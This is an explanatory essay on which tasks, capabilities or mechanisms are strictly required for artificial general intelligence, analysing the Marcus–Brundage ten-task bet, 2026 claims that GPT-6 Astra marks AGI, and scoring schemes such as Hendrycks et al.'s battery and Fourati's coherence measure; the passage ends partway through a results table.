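# Which tasks are strictly required for artificial general intelligence?

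## AGI, milestones and why forecasters list required tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. A chess program can only play chess, whereas a general system could draft a contract and then play an unfamiliar game. Breadth is different from skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, notes that a pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but is useless elsewhere, while he considers the first large language models general although they were barely articulate. Musser reports this view in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* and traces the term to a small group of researchers who still wanted to build thinking machines in the lean years of the 1990s. Companies and investors have since adopted the term, but it has no generally accepted definition, as Kahn observed in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved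 AGI.’* (2026).

Most of the proposals belong to one of three families. A cognitive definition requires a machine to match the full range of human mental abilities. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes a widely cited version that requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Under this kind of definition, a serious gap in one faculty, such as memory, counts against the machine however much money it earns.

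Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Under this definition, how the system does the work is irrelevant, and abilities that nobody pays for don't count.

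Under a learning definition, the measure is how quickly a system picks up something new. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, calls this "skill-acquisition efficiency". *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, by Notes from the Circus, summarises his argument that a good score on any one task proves little, because heavy training can hide an inability to generalise.

### From a missing task to a forecast

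There is no generally accepted test for AGI, as the AGI Society acknowledges in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). This makes the arrival of AGI difficult to predict. Proposed tests have accumulated since 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that a machine should pass for a human in conversation. The Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs people do for pay.

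Forecasters list tasks to get around disagreement about what intelligence is. A task here is a piece of work with a checkable result, so people who define intelligence differently may still agree on whether a machine has done it. Success on a whole family of tasks depends on a capability, such as long-term memory, which is much harder to observe directly. A milestone is a machine's first completion of a task that people take to mark progress towards AGI.

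The list that figured most in this year's arguments comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. They made a bet about ten tasks at the end of 2024. Roytburg describes the list as including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

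Turning such a list into a forecast takes only a little reasoning. The forecaster notes what machines still cannot do, asserts that there will be no AGI until they can, and estimates a date for each item. If every item really is required, AGI cannot come before the last of them. Writing T₁ to Tₙ for the dates at which machines first manage the n tasks:

date of AGI ≥ max(T₁, …, Tₙ)

The maximum in that formula makes the forecast very sensitive to the slowest task. In a hypothetical forecast where AI can do nine of the required tasks by 2030 but the tenth no earlier than 2045, AGI arrives in 2045 at the earliest. If a general system turns out not to need the tenth task, that bound drops to 2030. The forecast then moves by fifteen years because of a single judgement about what is required, with no change in the speed of technical progress.

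Marcus and Brundage chose a looser rule. According to the AGI Society, they would take success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, so the two slowest tasks cannot delay the verdict. But the rule specifies only what success would show. Concluding that Astra is not AGI because it cannot do most of these tasks requires the further premise that a general system would have to be able to do them, and that premise needs its own argument.

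The usual argument for listing a task as required is that people can do it, or that the human mind relies on the faculty involved. Humans are a natural place to look because theirs is the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, but they are a single example. The first artificial system of comparable breadth may be built differently, with strengths that make up for what it lacks, so a requirement based on humans may turn out to be optional.

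Language is a good example of how abilities can be related differently in people and machines. In people it is a distinct faculty, since brain damage can take away speech and comprehension but leave the ability to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he finds no clear separation between language and reasoning in language models, and he suggests that a machine that masters language can go on to acquire every other ability. If he is right, a list of required tasks based only on studies of human patients would be wrong to treat language as one skill among many. Marcus, by contrast, drew on psychology in a lecture reported by R&D World to argue that the mind has parts that work in different ways, that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does, and that developers should therefore combine several kinds of system. He may well be right about the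 mind, but psychology alone does not settle whether a machine needs the same division of labour.

### Language models, agents and harnesses

The present debate centres on large language models, which are programs containing an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers train a model by having it predict the next word in vast quantities of text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. To predict well, the model must learn grammar and a good deal about the world, because the next word often depends on facts. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, so the model does not retain what a user told it yesterday unless other software stores the information and feeds it back in.

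On its own, a language model only produces output in response to input. It becomes an agent when somebody gives it a goal and the means to act. It then chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats the process until it judges the job finished. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can fill out forms, update records, and install and troubleshoot software largely unaided once it has a goal, according to the company's description in Business Standard.

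The harness is the software that makes this possible. It feeds the model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out the actions it selects. People often leave the harness out when they talk about what "the AI" can do, but it greatly affects performance. On one test of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. So even if "models cannot remember" is true of the weights, it may not be true of the agent.

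Current systems also have what researchers call a jagged profile, performing far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also used the word "jagged", saying that the models were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones, R&D World reported. Astra's results are similarly uneven. OpenAI reports that the model solved 97.6% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% of AutomationBench, which requires a model to complete multi-step office workflows.

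Those two percentages are not on a common scale, and without a human score for comparison, the second does not prove that Astra is worse than an office worker. An everyday example from the same month is in some ways more informative. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, a model from the generation before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg that it succeeded, but that he had to supervise it for three hours.

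Lists of required tasks are harder to interpret because language models' abilities are jagged. People's abilities tend to be correlated, so an employer who hires a mathematician does not check whether she can copy a playlist. A language model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail an easy one, and failing the easy one is little evidence that it will fail the hard one. A list of tasks will therefore nearly always include a failure that critics can cite and an impressive success that enthusiasts can cite.

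### The claims of 2026

In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a test for AGI, which was whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. His guest Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered that AGI in this sense had already been achieved, but noted that Fridman had not required the company to last forever. Jacobs (2026) recounts in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang had in mind something like an app that many people use for a couple of months before it fades, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

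Brockman was more cautious that spring. He put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be jagged but could handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Because this standard covers only computer work, a system could meet it and still fail the Coffee Test.

By September Brockman had changed his position. At the launch of Astra on the 3rd, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, left it to users to decide whether this model met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He did not offer a criterion. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press account in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, Sam Altman, the company's chief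 executive, had reportedly dismissed it as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

Under an earlier agreement, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have stopped when OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The two firms dropped that condition in April, as Tech Trenches notes in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, so by September declaring AGI no longer affected the payments.

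Huang was blunter, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra and the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI had trained it. This time he did not mention the billion-dollar company or offer another definition. On an earnings call for the preceding quarter, he had called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI was already here for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The latter claim is odd because a general intelligence should not be limited to certain tasks.

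Marcus replied to both men. In his first reaction, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive and a genuine advance, judging by the reports he had seen, but said his judgement was very tentative and robustness was the key open question. To his knowledge, no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks. Three days later he allowed that Astra might meet one or two of them, if Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports him correctly. He also accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, and asked whether the head of Nvidia had a financial interest in the announcement. Huang plainly does, but Marcus has interests here too, since he has a bet on the ten tasks and has campaigned for a rival approach to AI for nearly a decade.

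Part of this disagreement is about facts. In early September, nobody outside OpenAI knew how reliably Astra would handle messy, open-ended jobs, and more testing can reduce that uncertainty. GDPval, OpenAI's own set of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, is an obvious test, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in the launch materials. The question of the billion-dollar company is also factual. Until somebody builds one with an AI model, or an agent builds one alone, "it's a hypothetical", as the technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg.

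Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about the test results. Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human level, than like AGI. For example, hardly any well-educated adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so a machine that fails at it does not clearly fall short of the human range. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before the companies did, thinks today's systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent one would not need to learn from the entire internet first. Bach and Agüera y Arcas could accept every published score and still disagree, because only Bach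 requires AGI to learn efficiently.

The clearest case is memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that agents had become so useful because they could write things down, and asked whether AGI would need something more, a model that learns continuously. Brockman regarded the mechanism as a detail. He cared about whether the system as a whole can learn from a user and adapt, and thought that recording memories in a scratchpad was one possible way to do that. He added that the scratchpad had already gone further than anyone could reasonably have expected. A forecaster who lists "continual learning" as a requirement must decide whether an agent that keeps good notes meets it, because a benchmark score cannot settle that question.

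## What it means for a task to be required

To say that AGI requires a task is to make a claim about every general system that anyone could build, including designs nobody has thought of yet. To make the claim exact, choose a definition of AGI and let G be the set of all feasible systems that meet it. "Feasible" means that people could build them with attainable materials, data and computing power. Let C(X) be the set of systems that can do task X. Then X is a strict requirement if every member of G can do it:

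X is strictly required if and only if G ⊆ C(X)

A single general system that cannot do X would refute the claim that X is required, but no number of failed systems can prove it. If engineers build a hundred systems that cannot do X and none is general, the claim remains unproven because it is about general systems, and each of the hundred may have fallen short for an unrelated reason, such as too little training data. The failures do lend the claim some support, especially if the systems had little in common apart from the lack of X. A proof would also have to cover systems nobody has built, for example by showing that no machine could meet the definition of general intelligence without being able to do X.

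Which tasks are required depends on how AGI is defined. A more demanding definition removes systems from G. The remaining systems can still do every task that all of G could do, so those tasks stay required, and others may become required. Two people who expect exactly the same machines to be built can therefore draw up lists of very different lengths. Some definitions also leave it unclear which systems belong to G. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to "human-level intelligence" because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare a machine with them.

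The words "can do" are also ambiguous. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that some definitions require only that a system could learn a task with a reasonable amount of experience. An adult who never went to school may be unable to read a novel but could learn to, and hardly anyone would deny that this person has general intelligence. So every AGI might be able to learn to read novels even if some can't read them yet.

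In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) tries to list only properties required by any general intelligence, "not merely by human intelligence contingently". He arrives at 23 candidates and examines six in depth. Whether any general intelligence would need a property is the right test, but applying it takes knowledge of minds that do not exist yet. Bakshi also wants each property to have support from at least two independent traditions, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Three of those four study people, so agreement among them is evidence about only one kind of mind.

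### One task, six claims

Someone who says that reading a novel and answering questions about it matters for AGI could mean any of six things.

| Kind of claim | What it means for the novel | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict requirement | Every feasible AGI can do it | One AGI that cannot |
| Definitional requirement | Every AGI can do it because the definition includes it | A reading of the definition that leaves it out |
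| Route-relative requirement | Every AGI built in a certain way, such as by training on text, can do it | One AGI built in that way that cannot |
| Sufficient condition | Anything that can do it is an AGI | One narrow program that can |
| Indicator | Success makes it more likely that AGI is near | Evidence that success is just as likely when AGI is far off |
| Claim about order | Some machine will do it before the first AGI exists | An AGI that arrives before any machine has done it, or is itself the first to do it |

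A definitional requirement trivially satisfies the formula for a strict one, because a system that can't do X is not in G. We can tell the two apart by removing X from the definition and asking whether any feasible system could meet the rest without being able to do X. For example, a definition that asks for the proficiency of a well-educated adult plainly includes reading novels. If reading is removed, we can at least imagine a system that learned law, physics and business from speech and video and never handled text. If someone could build that system, reading novels was only a definitional requirement.

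Requirements that apply only to one route to AGI still matter for forecasting when AGI will arrive, because the first AGI will arrive by some particular route. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence without a body is possible, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment because a rich and consistent simulated environment is hard to create. If both claims are right, robotics could delay the first AGI until someone makes a route without bodies practical, even though bodies are not strictly required.

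A single framework can contain several of these claims. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that Morris and colleagues published in 2023. They treat metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification, as prerequisites of generality. Physical abilities make a system more general, but it can be general without them. They also propose that the potential to replace human labour is sufficient to meet their minimum standard of performance. A forecaster who treated all of these as requirements would wait for physical abilities that are not necessary under the framework.

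The value of an indicator depends on how much more likely success is if AGI is near than if it is far off. A model that discusses *Moby-Dick* well may be drawing on the many essays about it in its training data, so success with an unpublished novel would be more informative. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks rely on indicators in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. As Johnson explains in a University of California article, they reject a single decisive test and look at increasingly demanding tiers of evidence, from adequate conversation to olympiad gold medals to revolutionary discoveries. They find that frontier language models already meet the first two tiers. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. His objection is about how strong the indicator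 is, and it would apply even if every score were accurate.

A task can be strictly required for AGI without being achieved before AGI. The first machine to do the task must come no later than the first AGI, but it may be the first AGI. A forecaster who wants advance warning therefore needs the stronger claim that some machine will do the task earlier. A task that machines do before AGI is also not necessarily required for it. Computers beat the world's best chess players long before anyone thought AGI had arrived, but this does not mean that a general system must play chess at that level.

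### Tasks, capabilities and mechanisms

People who say that AGI requires "memory" may mean a task, a capability or a mechanism. The task might be answering questions about a novel. The capability behind it might be retaining a long text, which would also help with a legal case or a year of correspondence. The mechanism would be one way of retaining the text, such as lasting changes to the model's weights.

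The claim grows stronger from task to capability to mechanism. Suppose that every system with the mechanism has the capability, and that every system with the capability can do the task. Then requiring the mechanism entails requiring the capability, which entails requiring the task, and any general system that fails at the task refutes all three claims. A general system that searched the novel afresh for each question and retained nothing between questions would show that the capability and the mechanism are not required, though the task still could be. One that retained the story without changing its weights would refute only the claim about the mechanism.

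This ordering fails if the capability is so vague that having it does not guarantee success at the task. For example, "understanding narrative" is a safer requirement than reading novels partly because a system that follows spoken stories could meet it, but mainly because it is harder to test. A critic who replaces a failed task with a loosely described capability makes the claim difficult to refute without giving any new reason to believe it.

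The best-known requirement on a mechanism is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon put forward in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. A physical symbol system holds symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. The expressions can refer to objects or describe processes the system can carry out. According to the hypothesis, such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" Newell and Simon meant that any system showing general intelligence would prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, which is a strict requirement under the formula above. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim and said it could be false.

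It is unclear how language models bear on this hypothesis. Newell and Simon noted that symbol systems closely resemble general-purpose computers, and language models run on such computers. If running on that hardware is enough to qualify, every AI program meets the requirement, which makes the hypothesis easy to defend but useless to a forecaster. If the program itself must work by manipulating explicit expressions, a language model that turned out to be generally intelligent might be a counterexample, though defenders could still look for symbols in its internal activity.

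Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis with the germ theory of disease, which has many exceptions but told doctors what kind of cause to look for. A claim about mechanisms can guide researchers in the same way even if the mechanism is not strictly required. There is also a general reason to expect that it won't be. Bakshi builds his argument on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that different lower-level arrangements can realise the same higher-level property. If that holds for memory or planning, no single mechanism for them is required.

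### AGI as a cluster of properties

Perhaps no property is strictly required for AGI, just as a dog can lose a leg, or its bark, and still be a dog. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies to AGI the philosophy of science concept of a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that tend to occur together because of underlying causal mechanisms. Biological species are the standard example. Their members share many traits through common ancestry and reproduction, but the traits vary and the boundaries between species are fuzzy. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is similar, in that reasoning, memory and perception support one another, and when one weakens, the others can partly make up for it.

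On this view the question changes from whether memory is required to how central it is. Reynolds distinguishes three kinds of centrality. An ability has structural centrality if others depend on it, as accumulated knowledge depends on long-term storage. It has impact centrality if damage to it lowers performance elsewhere, and stabilising centrality if improving it makes the whole system more reliable. Measuring the last two properly would mean degrading or enhancing one component of a system and recording what happens to the rest. Until such experiments exist, he proposes provisional weights:

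wᵢ = λgᵢ + (1 − λ)sᵢ, with λ between 0.6 and 0.9

Here gᵢ is how strongly ability i correlates with general intelligence in human test results, and sᵢ is a judgement of its structural importance. Each is scaled to sum to 1 across all abilities. Testers vary λ to see how much the total depends on it. Since λ is at least 0.6, most of the weight comes from correlations among people, and Reynolds acknowledges that these do not measure causes.

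Reynolds is trying to improve on a test battery that gives each of ten abilities 10%. He complains that it is too lenient towards a system with no long-term storage, which in his view lacks "something constitutive". But his illustrative weights, by themselves, make the scoring slightly more lenient towards such a system. They run from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for processing speed, with 7% for long-term storage. A system that had no long-term storage but was perfect in every other respect would score 93 with his weights, compared with 90 with equal weights.

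His stability measure deals with it more effectively. The Cluster Stability Index has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Profile stability (p) compares the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses before and after a disturbance, such as a delay, the removal of tools or a rewording of the questions. Halving every score would leave the pattern intact, so testers report the overall level separately.
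- Durable learning (d) is the share of newly taught material that the system retains in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later, without notes or tools.
- Error decay (e) is high if the system steadily reduces its mistakes over repeated attempts, typically five, with minimal feedback.

The index is their geometric mean:

CSI = (p × d × e)^(1/3)

If p and e are 0.9 but d is only 0.2, the index is about 0.55, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary average. If d is zero, the index is practically zero, however high the other scores are. This makes durable learning almost necessary for a good score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no member of the cluster is strictly necessary. Reynolds allows only partial substitution. He has no results from real models yet, and the scores in his examples are invented.

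A forecaster will object that a cluster has no threshold. If a system can belong to the cluster more or less, there is no day on which AGI arrives. Reynolds does suggest a top tier for general-purpose systems, requiring a weighted score above 90% and a stability index above 0.9, but he describes these figures as templates for regulators to replace once they have data. Any such threshold also reintroduces requirements. For the index to exceed 0.9, each of its parts must exceed 0.9³, or about 0.73, so a system would have to retain at least 73% of what it was taught. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 reduces that minimum to 51%, and the cluster account doesn't determine which threshold is correct.

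One can also accept the objection and give up the idea of a definite point at which AGI arrives. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of their essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on its gradual spread through society. Forecasters who agree can still predict when a system will retain most of what it learned a week earlier, but they would have to add a definition of AGI before calling that date its arrival.

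### Banning the word "AGI"

With so many definitions in use, some disputes about requirements may be only about words. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to find out. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. He begins with a puzzle from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, side and back. Once people separate the two senses, they no longer disagree.

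Chalmers's method of elimination tests whether a dispute is verbal. The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would settle at least part of the original dispute. If there is one, and the disagreement over it is not verbal too, the dispute has real content and the parties can turn to that sentence. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, except in rare cases where the banned term expresses an idea so basic that the language has no other way to state the issue. When the parties offer rival definitions, Chalmers suggests replacing the term with two numbered ones, one for each definition, and asking what they disagree about then.

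A dispute about the meaning of a word can have practical consequences. For instance, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft under their contract once depended on the meaning of "AGI". But a forecast of what machines will be able to do doesn't depend on what people call them.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for creating generally intelligent agents, whereas Ma and Narayanan deny that it is strictly necessary. The two sides are partly talking about different things, as becomes clear when their claims are restated without the words "AGI" and "intelligence". Fellous and colleagues describe intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. It is hard to see how anything could do that without a body. Ma and Narayanan list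 motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, none of which mentions a body.

"Embodiment" also has two senses. Ma and Narayanan use it to mean being physically present in space (embodiment₁). Fellous and colleagues use a broader sense (embodiment₂), which also covers simulated systems that sense and act on an environment in a continuing loop. Neither group holds that a general system needs embodiment₁. They are closer on embodiment₂ than the titles of their papers suggest, because Ma and Narayanan also think an intelligent agent has to interact with an outside environment that gives its symbols meaning.

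Some disagreement remains. Fellous and colleagues add that an embodied agent generally has a form with physical constraints and interacts with the physics of its world, even if that world is simulated. Ma and Narayanan think a purely digital environment can be enough. They imagine a language model that browses the internet, keeps its memory in files and writes its own tools, helped by a person who only follows its instructions. They believe an optimal version could complete tasks as complex as that person could manage. Without the banned words, the question is whether a system that has only ever dealt with files, websites and messages could learn to do everything a capable person can do through a computer. Ma and Narayanan's argument suggests that it could, while the hypothesis of Fellous and colleagues suggests that it could not, and evidence could show which is right.

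Two other disputes look less promising. Ma and Narayanan grant that physical intuition may need a body but deny that intelligence needs physical intuition. Both sides could agree that a disembodied system would be hopeless at making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Fellous and colleagues suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be key to the "actual" kind. Under the ban, they would have to name something that a system with the actual kind could do and one with the simulated kind could not. If they can, forecasters can try to predict when a machine will do it. Otherwise, the distinction may still matter to philosophers, but it doesn't affect any forecast of what machines will do.

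## How the definition of AGI decides what is required

Many definitions of AGI consist of a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results, and the rule does as much as the list to settle what is required. If a system has to pass every task, each one is a definitional requirement and a single failure disqualifies the system. If it only has to pass most of them, no single task is required, because a system that fails one can make up the number with the others. A system that must pass at least k of n tasks can afford n − k failures, which leaves a requirement on groups of tasks:

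of any n − k + 1 tasks, the system must pass at least one

If a definition of AGI requires a system to pass at least k of n tasks, every task is required when k equals n. When k is n − 1, no single task is required, but the system must pass at least one of any two.

### Eight passes out of ten

The bet between Marcus and Brundage shows how much a requirement on groups can demand. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe four of their ten tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. In the order of their list, these are:

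- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify.

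They treat eight passes out of ten as strong evidence of generality, not as a definition of it. If someone did adopt the rule as a definition, no single task would be required, but a system could fail at most two. It could not fail all three of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. A machine that did everything in the first two groups would have six passes and would still need two of the four hardest tasks.

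Hardly any human could meet that last condition, so it can't plausibly be a strict requirement for a system whose abilities are about as broad as a human's. In other respects the rule is oddly lenient, because a machine that could follow neither a film nor a novel would qualify if it managed the other eight tasks.

Of the individual tasks, the video game is probably the best candidate for a strict requirement, because it tests whether a system can learn something new in a few hours. A defender would still have to restate the task as learning unfamiliar rules quickly, in whatever form the system can take them in, because a blind adult cannot play most video games and is no less intelligent for it.

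Some features of the list exist because it was written for a bet. Marcus's earlier proposals included making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, but he and Brundage dropped physical tasks because they did not want the outcome to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Leaving these tasks out does not mean they think AGI can do without a body. The bet also allows about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. That is reasonable for testing what is technically feasible, but success with that much support would show little about whether a system could adapt by itself.

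The bet does not fully settle whether one system must do all eight tasks. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but permit some tailoring, and they let the judges consider how general the successful systems are. This matters a lot for a claim about AGI, because a collection of narrow programs could otherwise pass the test together. The AGI Society raises the same issue about OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Even if the proof survives scrutiny, Astra did not discover it. The formalisation is relevant to the last task on the list, but it covers only one proof, and a later clarification of the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

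Early forecasts reflected the difference between passing some tasks and passing enough of them. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On related Metaculus questions, the forecast was 99% that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and 90% for the proof task. The deadlines differ by two years, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it is consistent to expect AI to pass most of the individual tasks and still doubt that it will pass eight in time.

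### A score of 100%

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the strictest rule. It scores AI systems from 0% to 100% against the standard of a well-educated adult, and only 100% counts as AGI. Marcus, one of its 33 authors, has therefore endorsed both a rule that allows two failures in ten and one that allows none. The two are consistent only because the first rule, from the bet, is about evidence and the second is a definition.

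The score covers ten domains taken from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, with 10 points for each. This is the battery that Reynolds wanted to improve on. Its authors adapted the tests from those that psychologists give to people, and they split each domain into smaller abilities with their own points. Here are the results for GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025:

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
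|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of a short list while changing it | 2 | 4 |
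| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

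GPT-5's gain of 30 points came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, with smaller gains in reading, vision, working memory and general knowledge. Its scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change. It scored zero for storing associations, stories and exact wording, and zero out of four for avoiding invented facts.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still cited GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scores don't show how Astra or any other model from this year would do. Extrapolating from them would be unwise, because a rise of 30 points in two years doesn't show whether the domains that hadn't improved have done so since. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Anyone could apply the battery to a new model, because it specifies tasks for people to grade instead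 of relying on a fixed dataset, but two graders might arrive at different totals.

Since AGI means a score of 100%, this definition requires every item that carries points. One of the 100 points is for moving a pointer quickly and accurately, for example by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Another is for musical judgement, such as hearing which of two notes is higher. A tone-deaf system that could do everything else a well-educated adult can do would score 99% and fall short of AGI.

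Probably no one would defend musical judgement as a strict requirement, and even hearing as a whole is hard to defend as one. A well-educated adult born deaf would miss the ten points for auditory processing and two more for auditory working memory, so could score at most 88%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, which is a higher standard than a college degree. It is also higher than their one-sentence definition suggests, because many well-educated adults would not reach it.

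The case for requiring long-term storage is stronger. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a system unable to keep what it learns must take in the context again each time, and that longer inputs stop working as a substitute once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. This argument is based on what the work requires, not on how people remember. If it is right, any system that carries out long projects needs some form of lasting storage, though not necessarily the human form. Hendrycks and colleagues also class long inputs and search tools as "capability contortions" that hide the weakness, but a critic of their test battery could dispute this and still accept that storage matters.

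### Averages that punish a weak domain

A score of 100% requires full marks in all ten domains, but any lower score is an average that lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its worst parts, and they warn that a high total can hide severe amnesia. Their remedy is to report the ten domain scores next to the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead. He argues that general intelligence means adequate competence in every essential domain, so a score should fall sharply when one domain collapses. His measure uses the generalised mean, in which an exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ:

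AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), for p other than 0

AGI₀ = (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which Reynolds also uses in his stability index. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is even harsher on low scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score of all. To avoid picking a single exponent, Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1 and calls this the area under the curve.

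As percentages of the maximum, GPT-5's domain scores in the table above are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average is 57%, but their geometric mean is zero because one score is zero, and improving the other nine would not change that. Raising storage from 0% to 1% would increase the geometric mean to 39%. Raising it to 30% would bring the geometric mean to 54% and the ordinary average to 60%. The geometric mean therefore puts 39 points between no memory and almost no memory, though the two hardly differ for anyone who has to work with the system.

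To stop the measure from collapsing, Fourati replaces any zero with a very small number, 10⁻⁶, which he treats as the minimum detectable competence. His results, based on a slightly higher total of 58% for GPT-5, are as follows:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
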